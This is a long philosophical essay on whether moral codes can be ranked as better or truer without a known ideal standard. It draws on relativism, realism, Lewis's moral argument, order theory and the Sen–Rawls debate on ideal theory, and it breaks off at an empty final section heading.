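# Better and worse moral claims without a known moral truth

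## What does it mean to call one moral claim truer than another?

To make a comparative moral judgement is to rank one moral view above another without claiming that either is wholly correct. For example, someone might say that forbidding slavery is closer to the moral truth than permitting it. They can say this without having a complete account of morality, and no such account is generally accepted. Whether such judgements make sense and what could make them correct are questions in metaethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with the meaning and status of moral claims.

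In many other fields, the meaning of "closer to the truth" is clear. If a room is at 20 degrees, a guess of 19 is closer to the truth than a guess of 25, and a thermometer can confirm it. No instrument measures moral views this way. Measuring them would require an *ideal standard*, the complete and correct moral view against which all others could be compared. An ideal standard is *unspecified* when nobody can state it, whether because it is unknown, because there are several, or because there is none. *Comparative moral truth* is the claim that one moral view is nearer the truth than another, or better, without the further claim that either is wholly true. It matters a good deal whether such claims can hold while the standard is unspecified. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005), what seems to be at stake in the long dispute over moral facts is whether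 anyone can make sense of moral progress, or of backsliding, without authoritative standards that people might come to know.

### Five moral codes

A simple example makes the problem easier to handle. Take five moral codes that differ only in the following ways:

- A permits slavery.
- B forbids enslaving fellow citizens but permits enslaving foreigners.
- C forbids all slavery.
- D forbids all slavery and adds duties to animals.
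- E forbids all slavery and adds duties to distant strangers.

Many people would readily rank C above B and B above A, but the same people would hesitate between D and E. Some of them suppose that there is an answer they have not yet worked out. Others suspect that D and E improve on C in ways that cannot be measured on a common scale. These people also could not state a code that no change could improve. Combining D and E would not produce one, because the combined code would still have to settle many questions, such as what to do when an animal and a stranger need the same help.

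One code can be truer than another by containing more of the truth or by containing less error. In the easy part of the ranking, the step from B to C does both. C forbids everything that B forbids, so if C's ban on slavery is correct, "nobody may enslave a fellow citizen" is as true as "nobody may enslave anyone". It just leaves more out, and B's error is to permit enslaving people who aren't fellow citizens. But a code can also add truth and error together. One that forbade both slavery and all paid employment would correct B's omission but, most of us would think, add a new mistake.

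### Three things called "relative truth"

Someone who hears that C is truer than B, though perhaps not the final truth, may reply that moral truth is then "relative". Two common meanings of this reply conflict.

Most often the phrase means truth relative to a framework, such as a culture, a person or a set of norms. On the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004), "polygamy is morally wrong" may be true relative to one society and false relative to another, but it is neither true nor false absolutely. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* includes in its definition that no standpoint is uniquely privileged over all others. The idea is ancient. Herodotus tells how the Persian king Darius asked some Greeks what payment would persuade them to eat their dead fathers, as the Callatiae did, and they said nothing would. Darius then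 asked some Callatiae whether they would burn their fathers, as the Greeks did, and the question horrified them. Gilbert Harman, David Wong and John MacFarlane have developed much more careful versions of relativism, but the simple version is enough to show the contrast.

On the simple version of relativism, a society that moves from B to C has changed its framework without correcting a mistake. Under B it was true that a citizen might own a foreigner, and under C it is false. The citizens of C can sincerely call their code better, but only by C's standard, and the citizens of B can say the same of their own code with equal right. Critics find this intolerable. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they object that slavery then becomes just by the norms of a slave society and that nobody has a basis for judging one society better than another. Most relativists answer that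 such judgements never needed a non-relative foundation. On that answer, people can still compare societies, but they always do so by the standard of a particular framework.

Marxist writers used the phrase to mean nearly the opposite, a partial truth that approximates an absolute one. In *Anti-Dühring* (1877), Friedrich Engels argued against Eugen Dühring, a German philosopher who claimed that moral principles have a validity like that of mathematics, independent of history and national differences. Engels accepted that some truths are eternal, such as that twice two makes four or that Napoleon died on 5 May 1821. But he argued that the study of human society yields hardly any beyond platitudes of that sort, and that knowledge advances there, as elsewhere, through "a series of relative errors" which later generations correct.

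Engels's best illustration comes from physics. Boyle's law holds that at constant temperature the volume of a gas varies inversely with its pressure. The chemist Henri Victor Regnault found that the law fails for gases that pressure can liquefy, as they near the point of liquefaction. Engels remarked that if Regnault had therefore declared the law an error, he would have committed a far greater error than the one in the law. Instead, Regnault kept investigating and established that the law is approximately true and holds within limits, which later work might narrow again.

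Engels then applied the idea to morals. He saw Christian-feudal, bourgeois and proletarian moralities in force side by side in the Europe of his day. He held that none of them was true "in the sense of absolute finality", but that the proletarian morality contained the most elements that promised to last. He thought it beyond doubt that morality had on the whole progressed, and he expected a "really human morality" only in a society that had overcome class divisions and forgotten them. He therefore ranked moral views while denying that any existing view was final, and he placed the final one in a future whose outlines he did not claim to know.

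It is less clear that Engels was ranking moralities by truth. A morality may seem likely to last because it has strong backers, and a slave code could outlast its rivals by force. He also held that every moral theory so far had ultimately been a product of its society's economic conditions. If so, it is hard to see what successive moralities are approaching, other than the next set of conditions. He wrote that in a society without any motive for theft, people would laugh at a preacher who solemnly proclaimed "Thou shalt not steal" as an eternal truth. But a rule can be correct even if nobody is tempted to break it and repeating it is pointless.

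About thirty years later, V. I. Lenin defended Engels in *Materialism and Empirio-criticism* (1909) against Alexander Bogdanov, a fellow Russian Marxist. Bogdanov had read Engels as rejecting all unconditional truth and had called the few eternal truths Engels accepted an inconsistency. Lenin's reply separates the two meanings of "relative" better than Engels does. He held that absolute truth is the sum of relative truths, and that each scientific discovery adds to it. He compared knowledge to a picture of a model. The picture's contours depend on the historical circumstances of the people who draw it, but whatever those circumstances are, the picture depicts a model that exists independently of them, and the likeness is improving. Lenin understood relativism as denying that there is any model, which goes further than admitting that all knowledge is limited.

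In these terms B is a poor likeness and C a better one. B caught a moral truth about owning people but drew its boundary in the wrong place, at citizenship, and C moved the boundary outwards. Lenin himself did not describe moral claims this way. His examples are the discovery of alizarin (a red dye) in coal tar, the discovery of electrons in the atom and the date of Napoleon's death, none of which is ethical. The difference matters when we ask how anyone knows that there is an absolute truth behind the relative ones. Lenin found this question in Joseph Dietzgen, the self-taught philosopher from whom he took the comparison of a picture and its model. Dietzgen answered that the knowledge is innate. Lenin treated this as a slip and preferred Dietzgen's added remark that experience confirms it. That is a fair reply for chemistry, since a chemist who claims to have found a dye in coal tar can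 produce the dye. It is much harder to say what experience would confirm that there is a complete morality which C portrays better than B.

Comparative truth, the subject from here on, commits a person to less than Lenin's picture does and to more than simple relativism allows. To say that C is truer than B in this sense is to say that C is the better code, and not merely by C's own standards. This leaves open whether a complete morality exists and whether it would include any part of C. Someone who accepts the picture and the model can derive the comparison from them, because a better likeness must be a likeness *of* something. But they can't be derived from the comparison, since a person can be sure that C improves on B and have no opinion about the model.

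### Realism, anti-realism and expressivism

How much the comparison can mean depends on what moral claims are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides the field by two questions, whether moral claims purport to report facts and whether some of them are true. *Moral realists* answer yes to both. For a realist, "slavery is wrong" is true if it gets the facts right, just as "Nyx is a black cat" is. C can be closer to the facts than B, as one witness's account of an accident can be closer than another's. Many realists add that moral facts are objective, meaning they do not depend on what anyone thinks about them.

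*Moral anti-realism* is the denial of that fuller position, and it comes in several forms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* illustrates one of them, non-objectivism, with a diamond. It is an objective fact that the diamond is made of carbon, and everybody could be wrong about it. It is also a fact that the diamond is worth $1,000, but this fact depends on us, and if we all came to think the diamond was worth more, it would be. Non-objectivists hold that moral facts are like the price. Error theorists hold that moral claims are attempts to state truths, but that none of them is true because the world contains nothing that could make them true. They see talk of right and wrong roughly as an atheist sees talk of God. Non-cognitivists deny that moral claims are attempts to state truths at all.

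A moral relativist can also be a moral realist. Someone might hold, for example, that different castes have different duties and that this is an objective fact about the universe.

*Expressivism* is the form of non-cognitivism that matters most for later arguments. It holds that moral judgements express attitudes, such as approval or the acceptance of a norm, and do not describe anything. Expressing an attitude differs from reporting one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* gives the example of a person who conveys her dislike of something. She can say that she dislikes it, which is a statement about herself and may be false, or she can boo. On the simplest expressivist view, "slavery is wrong" is closer to the boo. Ranking C above B then presumably expresses a preference for C.

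The simple view faces a difficulty called the Frege–Geach problem, after Gottlob Frege and Peter Geach. A speaker can assert "if C is better than B, then B needs reform" without preferring C to B, so the words "C is better than B" cannot get their meaning in that sentence from a preference she expresses. Yet they must mean the same there as when she asserts them alone, or she could not validly combine the two statements to conclude that B needs reform. Expressivists have put much effort into this problem. Simon Blackburn's *quasi-realism* is an attempt to show that people are entitled to reason with moral judgements and treat them as true or false, even though no moral facts underlie them. If it succeeds, an expressivist is entitled to say "C is truer than B".

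In the version of their argument given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism*, realists say that some moral sentences are true, that a sentence is true only if something makes it true, and that the things that make some moral sentences true must therefore exist. Anti-realists can reject the first premise by saying that no moral sentence is true, or the second by saying that a sentence can be true because it coheres with other sentences, without matching anything in the world. Even if the argument works, applying it to "C is better than B" shows only that something makes this comparison true, not that a complete moral code does, since a relation between C and B might be enough.

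### When nobody can state the standard

A standard can be unspecified in three quite different situations, and each brings a different difficulty.

The moral truth may be *unknown*, meaning that one complete and correct morality exists but nobody can state it. Realists about objective moral facts have to take this possibility seriously, because what makes a fact objective is that everyone could be mistaken about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the resulting tension between wanting moral facts to be objective and wanting a guarantee that people can discover them. The difficulty is one of evidence. Nobody can compare B and C with the true morality to see which is closer, so people's confidence in C must have some other source, which needs to be explained.

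There may be several standards of moral truth. Perhaps, as Wong holds, human nature limits how far moral systems can diverge and still count as true moralities, without narrowing them down to one. Suppose two complete moralities are equally correct, but one gives more weight to suffering wherever it occurs and the other to human need. Both rank C above B, but the first may well rank D above E while the second reverses them. "Nearer the truth" then depends on which truth is meant, and it is difficult to say which comparisons still hold when the standards disagree. A cautious answer would keep only the rankings on which all the standards agree, which would leave D and E unranked.

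There may also be *no* moral truth, as error theorists believe. Better evidence would not help then, because the problem is what the comparison means. C cannot be nearer than B to a truth that doesn't exist, and "C is morally better than B" looks like another moral claim that is meant to be true but isn't. A person who accepts this and still wants to rank the codes has to explain "better" without appealing to closeness to moral truth. She might appeal to the defects that C removes from B, or to the attitudes that her ranking expresses.

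Nobody can tell from the ranking alone which of these situations is actual. We would expect people to agree firmly about A, B and C and hesitate over D and E if they were partly ignorant of a single moral truth. We would expect the same if there were two overlapping moral truths, or if there were none and people's attitudes had settled about slavery but not yet about animals and strangers.

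## Does "better" imply that there is a best?

A person who ranks C above B but declines to say whether a perfect moral code exists faces an old objection, which is that calling one code better than another already means measuring both against a perfect one. If that is right, nobody can make the comparison and stay neutral about the perfect code, and anyone who doubts that it exists must also give up the ranking of A, B and C.

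### The argument from degrees

An early argument that imperfect things must be measured against a perfect standard appears in Plato's *Republic*. Socrates and his companions have settled on accounts of justice, sobriety, bravery and wisdom, and one companion calls the result measurably satisfactory. Socrates disagrees, because "nothing that is imperfect is the measure of anything". He says the proper measure is the idea of the good, but admits that none of them knows it adequately. He thinks every soul pursues the good and senses that it is real, but cannot grasp what it is. He therefore believes in an ideal standard that he cannot specify. He harshly compares people who hold true opinions without knowledge to blind men who go the right way. But the blind men do go the right way, so even on his view a person can judge correctly without knowing the measure.

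In *Phaedo*, Plato argues that anyone who notices that a thing falls short of a standard must already have known the standard. Two equal sticks can look equal at one time and unequal at another, but equality itself is never unequal, so the sticks fall short of it. People notice this as soon as they use their senses, so they must have acquired the knowledge before birth, and Socrates extends the conclusion to goodness and justice. When his companion Simmias doubts that most people can give an account of these things, Socrates infers that they have forgotten what they knew and are gradually recollecting it. The theory would explain why someone can rank B and C correctly without being able to state the ideal, but it requires a life before birth.

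In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas used the idea that "better" implies a best in *Summa Theologica*, in the fourth of his five arguments for the existence of God. He observed that some things are more good, true or noble than others. He argued that "more" and "less" apply to things according to how closely they resemble a maximum, as a hotter thing more closely resembles the hottest, so there must be something truest, best and noblest. He added that the maximum of any kind causes everything else of that kind, as fire causes heat, and he identified the cause of all goodness with God. Augros (2005) translates him as saying that things "approach" the maximum, which is very close to the phrase "nearer the truth".

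The version of this argument that most people meet today comes from C. S. Lewis's *Mere Christianity* (1952), which began as radio talks during the Second World War. Lewis asks whether any change in moral ideas has ever been an improvement. He argues that anyone who calls the new ideas better than the old is "measuring them both by a standard", which he calls Real Morality and holds to be independent of what people think. He compares this to two people's ideas of New York, one of which can be truer than the other only because New York is a real place. If each person meant a town in his own head, neither idea could be truer.

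People in England stopped executing witches because they stopped believing in them, which Lewis regards as an advance in factual knowledge, not a moral advance. Similarly, if the citizens of B permitted the enslavement of foreigners only because they believed that foreigners felt no pain, the move to C might have corrected that factual mistake without changing their moral views. Lewis's argument therefore requires cases in which people agree about the facts and one moral view is still better.

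Without the theology, the argument runs as follows:

1. C is a better moral code than B.
2. One moral code is better than another only if it comes nearer to some standard.
3. The standard for moral codes is itself a perfect code, complete and correct.
4. So a perfect code exists.

The *Phaedo* adds a claim about knowledge:

5. Nobody can judge that one thing comes nearer to a standard than another without already knowing the standard.
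6. So whoever judges that C is better than B already knows the perfect code, at least dimly.

An error theorist would reject premise 1, but the person who ranks the codes accepts it. Premise 2 is fairly harmless as long as "standard" can mean any way of measuring. The argument depends mainly on premise 3, which Lewis reaches in one step when he moves from "a standard" to "some Real Morality". A kitchen scale provides a standard for weight without being the heaviest thing in the kitchen. Socrates' remark about imperfect measures confuses two ways in which a measure might be perfect. A measure should be accurate, but it need not have the greatest possible amount of whatever it measures.

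Plato also drew a distinction that helps with the reply. Márquez explains in *Measure and the Arts in Plato's Statesman* that in the *Statesman*, a later dialogue, a character called the Stranger distinguishes measuring things relative to one another from measuring them relative to a mean. One speech can be longer than another even if there is no right length for a speech, but calling it *too* long supposes a right length that it exceeds. Premise 3 depends on "better" working like "too long", when it may work like "longer".

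### Rankings with and without a top

The mathematics of orders offers a way to test whether comparisons alone could ever yield a perfect code. Write x ≥ y for "x is at least as good as y". This relation is a *partial order* if it meets three conditions:

- Every code is at least as good as itself.
- If x ≥ y and y ≥ z, then x ≥ z. This property is called transitivity.
- If x ≥ y and y ≥ x, then x and y are the same code. In other words, there are no ties.

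Code x is better than code y when x ≥ y holds and y ≥ x does not. This does not require every pair of codes to be ranked.

A *greatest* code is at least as good as every other code. A *maximal* code merely has nothing ranked above it. Every greatest code is maximal, because a code that is at least as good as all the others cannot have a better one above it. But a maximal code need not be greatest, as the last of these three structures illustrates:

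- **A top.** A, B and C are the only codes. C is greatest.
- **An endless ascent.** Every code leaves some injustice standing that another code would remove without adding any of its own. Each code then has a better one above it, as each whole number has a larger one above it, and no code is even maximal.
- **Two maximal codes.** D and E each improve on C, neither improves on the other, and there are no further codes. Both are maximal and neither is greatest.

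C is better than B in all three structures, but only one of them contains a greatest code, so "C is better than B" does not by itself entail that there is a best code. The economist Amartya Sen makes the related point that we can compare the heights of two mountains without mentioning Everest.

An endless series of better moral codes need not approach an ideal, though a defender of the ideal might say it must. The series 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on never reaches 1 but gets as close to it as anyone likes, while the series 1, 2, 3 and so on approaches nothing. As rankings, the two are exactly alike, since each has a lowest member, a next one above it, and no last. They differ only in the distances between their members. Someone who knows which codes are better than which, but not how far apart they are, therefore cannot tell whether an ideal lies beyond the series. When Lewis says that one code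 conforms to the standard "more nearly", he assumes distances that the ranking does not supply.

The defender could also combine D and E, but this may not produce a best code, because the combined code has at least two versions. When an animal and a stranger need the same help, one version favours the animal and the other favours the stranger. If each version improves on both D and E, and neither improves on the other, the ranking again has two maximal codes and no greatest one.

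A finite list of codes always has at least one maximal code. If we start with any code and keep moving to a better one, transitivity prevents us from returning to an earlier code, so we must eventually reach a code that no other code on the list is better than. But a code can be maximal, or even greatest, without being good. On a list containing only A and B, B is the greatest code even though it permits the enslavement of foreigners.

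In ordinary language, too, we can reason with a comparative without knowing the standard behind it. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, repeat an example in which someone invents the word "glof" and says, truly, that John is glofer than Mary and Mary is glofer than Fred. We can conclude that John is glofer than Fred without any idea what "glof" means. The example doesn't imply that a perfectly glof person exists. The principles about comparison that they defend, including transitivity, all hold for the whole numbers ranked by size, even though there is no largest whole number.

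Dorr and colleagues also argue for a controversial principle called Comparability. It implies that if two codes can be ranked for goodness at all, they can be ranked against each other, so either one is better or they are equally good. If Comparability is true, D and E cannot be unranked, contrary to what believers in parity or incomparability would say. This gives the objector only limited help. If D and E are equally good and are the only codes on the list, both are best if we allow ties, but we still have no reason to call either perfect. Comparability is also compatible with an endless series of codes, each better than the last.

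Some philosophers doubt even that "better than" is transitive. Larry Temkin has argued that x can be better than y, and y better than z, though x is not better than z. If z were better than x, the three would form a cycle, and even a finite list could lack a maximal member. Any such cycle would also refute premise 2, because ranking things by their fixed distances from one standard can't produce a cycle. So an objector who relies on a single standard also needs transitivity.

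Dancy (2005), in *Essentially Comparative Concepts*, shows how a cycle might arise and why it need not. His example has three options and six principles. On the five principles that apply to all three options, x scores 9 in total, y scores 6 and z scores 2. The sixth applies only to x and z, and gives them −2 and 10. If that principle counts only when both options being compared have a score on it, x beats y and y beats z, but z beats x by 12 to 7. Dancy removes the cycle by giving y a zero on the sixth principle instead of leaving it blank, which makes the totals for x, y and z 7, 6 and 12. He compares this to a rule that judges people by their sexual behaviour but applies only to the married. An unmarried person neither gains nor loses by such a rule, so a score of zero is accurate.

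Dancy thinks that how good a thing is can depend on the alternative to it. The explorer Wilfred Thesiger crossed the Empty Quarter of Arabia by camel, and wrote that the journey would have been a stunt if he could have gone by car. If any moral comparisons depend on the alternatives in this way, one can't make them by measuring each item separately against an ideal and then subtracting.

### Taller and straighter

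Even if most comparatives don't need a top, moral ones might, because of what moral words mean. The logic of orders doesn't rule this out. Linguists who study gradable adjectives, including Christopher Kennedy and Louise McNally, distinguish them by the kind of scale they use. "Tall" has an *open* scale, with no greatest possible height, so one person can be taller than another though nobody could be perfectly tall. "Straight" has a scale that is *closed* at the top, because a line with no bends is completely straight and nothing could be straighter. A simple test is to add "completely", which makes sense with "straight" but is odd with "tall".

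Moral words differ in how naturally they combine with "completely" and "perfectly". "Completely just" and "perfectly just" both sound natural, which suggests that justice, like straightness, has a maximum, and that a code would be perfectly just if it permitted no injustice. "Completely true" is also ordinary English. But "completely good" sounds strained, and "a perfectly good bicycle" is only a bicycle with nothing much wrong with it. So saying that C is *better* than B doesn't obviously imply a maximum, but saying that C is *more just* or *truer* does suggest one.

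Premise 3 is too strong even for a closed scale. A carpenter can tell which of two warped boards is straighter by holding a taut string along each and comparing the gaps, even if no perfectly straight board exists. The string sags slightly, but the carpenter still ranks the boards correctly as long as the sag is much smaller than the difference between the gaps. In this sense, an imperfect thing is often the measure of something, contrary to what Socrates thought.

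The scale may also have a top that no code can reach. We can understand "a code that permits no injustice" without being able to list every injustice, just as we can understand "no bends" without a list of possible bends. Understanding the description does not guarantee that any code fits it. If every way of dividing help between the animal and the stranger wrongs one of them, every code permits some injustice, but it still makes sense to call one code more just than another.

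Heat turned out to be a bad example for Aquinas's purposes. Temperature has a lowest value, absolute zero, but thermodynamics sets no highest, so hotter things do not approach a hottest. Feser (2009), in *Aquinas*, replies that modern readers make too much of the example. On his reading, Aquinas never claimed that everything that comes in degrees has a maximum, and mentioned heat only because medieval science traced all heat to fire. The argument concerns goodness, truth and nobility. Feser says Aquinas held that these are convertible with one another and with being, so that their highest degrees are all the same thing, which is also the most fully real. This answers the objection about heat, but the maximum now follows from a large theory about what it is to exist, and calling one moral code better than another does not commit anyone to that theory.

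### Better without good

If something can be better without there being a best, it may also be better without being good. Burning a thumb is better than burning the whole hand, though neither is good. Likewise, code B is better than code A but still bad. In *Detaching Betterness From Value*, Rønnow-Rasmussen (2023) asks whether one thing can be better than another even when neither has any value, good or bad.

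Rønnow-Rasmussen discusses three cases. In the first, the existing state of affairs has no value, and someone thinks any change would be better as long as it did not lead to something bad. In the second, a person judges that a blank canvas is better with a yellow spot on it but doesn't think the spotted canvas is good. In the third, a man considers the position of an armchair neither good nor bad until his partner moves it. He then says "This is better", because he can now reach the lamp without getting up. Rønnow-Rasmussen asks whether the man must also believe that reaching the lamp without getting up is good.

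Those who say that value must be involved somewhere, whom Rønnow-Rasmussen calls conservatives, can reply that the *change* may be good even if its outcome is not. He answers that it is odd to compare a change with a canvas. They can also reply that the yellow spot may be good as the start of a good painting, and the armchair's position as a means to comfort. He answers that calling something a means may only describe what it leads to, without assigning it any value of its own. Besides, several theories explain "better" in terms of what people prefer or have reason to prefer, and a person can prefer one thing to another without valuing either.

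Rønnow-Rasmussen is inclined to think that betterness without value is possible. But he offers no conclusive answer, and he grants that his examples are not worked out well enough to establish it. The armchair seems to me the weakest of them — 

the man's reason for saying "This is better" is a convenience, and if he cared nothing for convenience he would have no reason to say it. But the dispute is over whether at least one of the two things compared must have *some* value. Neither side supposes that there must be a third thing with the greatest possible value.

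Betterness without value would not protect moral comparisons from error theory either. Rønnow-Rasmussen stresses that his subject is the logic of "better", and that this logic leaves open which judgements are true, or whether they have truth values at all. An error theorist could accept everything he says about the canvas and still deny that C is better than B.

### A criterion, and a truth

Lewis is right that *something* has to settle the comparison. It could be a criterion such as this: if two codes differ only in whom they permit people to enslave, and one permits everything the other does and more, the more permissive code is worse. This criterion ranks C above B and B above A. It does not rank D against E, which both forbid all slavery and differ about other things. It is also far from a complete morality, since it doesn't cover promises, punishment or the care of children.

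A slaveholder could propose the opposite criterion, and Lewis's New York example is persuasive here. If each side only reports the criterion it happens to use, they disagree no more than two people who are each describing an imaginary town. Someone who holds that C is better, and not merely by C's own standards, must think either that her criterion is the right one to use or that something about B and C makes C better whatever criterion anyone prefers. This is a substantial commitment that an anti-realist needs to explain. But it is only about slavery, so a person can accept it without having an opinion on whether the rest of morality forms a complete and correct whole.

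A similar argument weakens the claim about knowledge in the *Phaedo*. A person can check whether two sticks are equal in length by laying them side by side and seeing whether one extends past the other. She needs to understand "longer", and she can then explain perfect equality as neither stick being longer. So she can get the ideal from the comparison without knowing it beforehand. Likewise, someone who understands "better" can explain "best" as "at least as good as every other" and leave open whether anything fits that description.

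"Truer" is a stronger claim than "better", although Lewis treats them as two ways of putting the same point. One map of New York can be better than another because it is easier to read, but it is truer only if it matches the city more closely. The comparison may still depend on only a small part of the truth. If two maps differ only over whether a certain bridge exists, the one that is right about the bridge is truer. B and C differ only over the enslavement of foreigners. If it is true that enslaving them is wrong, C is truer than B, whether or not a complete moral truth exists. If there is no truth about the matter, C may still be better than B by some criterion, but it is not closer to the truth.

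## Can moral reform do without a picture of the ideal?

The criterion about slavery lets us rank C above B without describing a perfect code. But people often compare codes because they want to reform the one they live under, and a reformer has to choose among many possible changes, some of them hard to undo. Political philosophers have long argued over whether this choice requires a picture of the perfectly just society. They mostly discuss institutions, but much of what they say also applies to moral codes.

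### Ranking imperfect societies

The argument is largely about John Rawls, who asked in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their place in it. Rawls thought a theory of the perfectly just society had to come before any theory of how to deal with injustice, partly because we judge existing institutions by how far they depart from the ideal. Sen (2008) disagreed in *The Idea of Justice*, a lecture he gave while finishing a book of the same title. He holds that identifying a perfectly just society is neither necessary nor sufficient for choosing between real ones.

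Sen argues that moral reform does not need a picture of the ideal. Knowing that Everest is the tallest mountain does not help us compare Kilimanjaro with Mount McKinley, and hearing that the *Mona Lisa* is the perfect picture does not help someone choose between a Picasso and a Dalí. His political example is the United States at the time of the lecture, when more than 40 million people had no medical insurance. If everyone had been insured and every other problem had remained, the country would still not have been perfectly just, but we could hardly regard it as equally unjust. Sen adds that the people who campaigned against slavery did not think abolition would make the world perfectly just. They thought slavery was intolerable, and they did not need to agree on what a perfect society would look like.

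The mountains are a rather easy example because anyone can measure their heights in metres, whereas justice has no agreed unit. The paintings are a closer match, but people disagree about which painting is better.

Sen also argues that knowing what a perfectly just society looks like would not be enough to rank the others. Societies fall short of the ideal in different ways. One may censor newspapers while another lets poor people go hungry, and we can't work out which failure is worse from a description of a society that does neither. Ranking societies by how closely they resemble the ideal can also mislead. Sen observes that a blend of red and white wine is more like red wine than pure white is, yet someone whose favourite is red may like the blend least of the three.

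There may not even be an ideal to identify. Sen imagines three children quarrelling over a flute. Anne is the only one who can play it, Bob is so poor that he has no toys, and Carla made it. A utilitarian, an egalitarian and a libertarian may each find the answer obvious and give the flute to a different child. Sen thinks all three have serious and impartial arguments, so there may be no perfectly just answer. But some answers are clearly worse than others. A fourth child who can't play, has plenty of toys and did none of the work would be a worse choice than Anne, Bob or Carla, because none of the arguments favours that child. This is true even if nobody can rank the three against one another. In that case, each of them is maximal, meaning that no other choice is better, but none is greatest, meaning at least as good as every other choice.

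### Where the principles come from

Valentini, in *A Paradigm Shift in Theorizing About Justice?*, agrees that nobody needs an account of perfect justice to see that arbitrary arrests make a society less just, other things being equal. But she replies that this would count against all theories of justice, not only theories of perfect justice, because nobody needs *any* theory to see it. People turn to theory when their intuitions are unsure or conflict. For example, they may wonder whether a society that arbitrarily arrests some citizens is more unjust than one that leaves some destitute, or whether a society with the death penalty is less just than one that has abolished it but suffers many more serious crimes.

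Valentini argues that Rawls's theory helps with some of these questions, even though it describes an ideal. Its principles require equal basic liberties, fair equality of opportunity, and economic inequalities that benefit the worst-off as much as possible. Rawls gives liberty priority over opportunity, and opportunity priority over the position of the worst-off. Anyone who accepts this order must rank the society with arbitrary arrests below the one with destitution, provided that the destitute keep their basic liberties. Rawls's principle about the worst-off also lets us rank institutions by how the worst-off fare under them. Valentini admits that the theory leaves other comparisons open, such as how to weigh one basic liberty against another, but she sees that as a reason to develop it further.

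However, the ranking in the case of arrests and destitution comes from the order of priority, not from the picture of the ideal. Two people could agree that a perfectly just society would satisfy all of Rawls's principles but disagree about which violation is worst, and so rank the two societies in opposite ways. Sen is therefore right that a picture of the perfect society does not settle the comparison. Valentini is also right that people need general principles when they have no clear intuitions, and that they may find some of these principles while working out an ideal. Sen accepts that some of the ideal theorists' arguments happen to apply to comparisons.

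Reformers may also need an ideal to know when reform is complete. On some theories, such as utilitarianism, justice can always increase, because total happiness can. Valentini points out that on other theories justice has a cut-off, beyond which "more just" makes no sense, and reformers would then want to know where it is. Robeyns (2010), in *Are transcendental theories of justice redundant?*, gives the example of a liberal society in which many citizens believe that men and women already enjoy full justice. To assess this belief, someone has to say what full justice between them would require. A single remaining injustice would refute it, but confirming it would take a complete list of those requirements. Even that list could leave out every part of justice that doesn't concern relations between men and women.

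### The low-peak problem

Most of these examples compare two societies that differ in only one respect. A reformer also has to think about what each change will make possible later. Valentini (2012), in *Ideal vs. Non-ideal Theory*, treats this as a separate dispute, between theories of the end state and theories of the transition. In 2010 the philosopher A. John Simmons, who defends Rawls's approach, used the comparison with mountains to argue against Sen. If we want to reach the highest peak, he said, we need to know more than which of two lower peaks is higher, because the next higher step may lead away from it.

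Suppose four social arrangements in a row score 5, 7, 4 and 10 for justice, and a society can move only between neighbours. A reformer who starts at 5 and accepts only improvements will move to 7 and stop, because the arrangements on either side are worse. She has compared the arrangements correctly, but she can reach 10 only by first making her society worse.

Robeyns imagines a society that scores 50 on a scale where 100 is perfectly just. It can move to either 70 or 55. From 70 it can get no further than 80, but from 55 it can reach 95. A reformer who compares only the next steps chooses 70 and loses the chance of reaching 95. Robeyns concludes that reformers need an account of their ultimate goal.

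Sen replied that the conclusion does not follow. He accepts that reformers should compare whole paths, including how just a society is at each stage, but this still requires only comparisons. In this example he seems to be right. To choose correctly, the reformer needs to know that 95 is better than 80 and that only the path through 55 leads to 95. Removing the perfectly just society, at 100, from the scale would not change her choice. She does need to see further than the next step, which is demanding, but she can do that without knowing the ideal.

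The low-peak problem also gives no reason to doubt the ranking itself. An arrangement that scores 7 is better than one that scores 5, even if it doesn't lead to anything better.

### Why low peaks may be common

In *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), the philosopher Gerald Gaus pictures possible social arrangements as a landscape. Similar arrangements lie close together, and the height of each represents how just it is. If every institution contributed to justice independently of the others, the landscape would slope up to a single summit, and reformers could reach it by improving one institution at a time, in any order. But when institutions interact, the landscape becomes *rugged*, with many peaks of different heights.

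For example, suppose a country's judges investigate crimes. Reformers want the judge to become a neutral umpire and each side to have a lawyer who gathers evidence. If they change only the judge's role, nobody investigates, and if they only add the lawyers, the lawyers and the judge interfere with each other's work. Both changes together might make trials fairer, but either alone makes them worse, so the old system is a low peak.

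Suppose a society has twenty features, each of which can take one of two forms. There are then 2<sup>20</sup> possible arrangements, or just over a million, and each has twenty neighbours that differ from it in a single feature. Suppose also that the features interact so much that the scores are effectively random. An arrangement is a peak if it scores higher than all of its neighbours. Since it and its twenty neighbours are all equally likely to have the highest score in the group, the chance that it is a peak is 1 in 21, and we should expect about 50,000 peaks in total. Real institutions are not random, but a cautious reformer can still get stuck on a peak.

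In *Political Philosophy as the Study of Complex Normative Systems*, Gaus (2018) says that if institutions interact in this way, then under the conditions he specifies we almost certainly have to choose between making local improvements in justice and pursuing the ideal. He calls this the Choice. He does not conclude that we should pursue the ideal, because people understand arrangements close to their own far better than distant ones and may be wrong about which arrangement is most just and how just it would be. Someone who pursues the ideal gives up fairly certain improvements for a much less certain one.

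The row of four arrangements shows how much this uncertainty matters. Suppose a society at 7 can't return once it moves to 4, and that it then either reaches 10, with probability *p*, or stays at 4. The expected score of leaving is 10*p* + 4(1 − *p*), which exceeds 7 only if *p* is more than one half. If the far peak scores 8 instead of 10, *p* must be more than three quarters. The four arrangements rank the same in both cases, so to tell whether the risk is worth taking, a reformer needs to know how much better some arrangements are than others as well as how they rank.

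Even a favourable expected score might not justify the move, because the people who live through the bad period may not be the ones who enjoy the result. If a society with code C could reach some excellent code only by returning to B and enslaving foreigners for a generation, many people would refuse, whatever the expected score.

Wiens (2014) describes a common view that ideals are targets we should try to reach, if only by small steps. In *The False Promise of Ideal Guidance on the Target View*, Carroll argues that defenders of this view underestimate how hard it is to work out what the target is and how to reach it. This objection also raises a difficulty for Sen's reply to Robeyns, since comparing long paths requires some of the same knowledge about distant arrangements. But we can stop comparing paths at the point where we no longer have evidence about them.

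### Closer to the ideal, but worse

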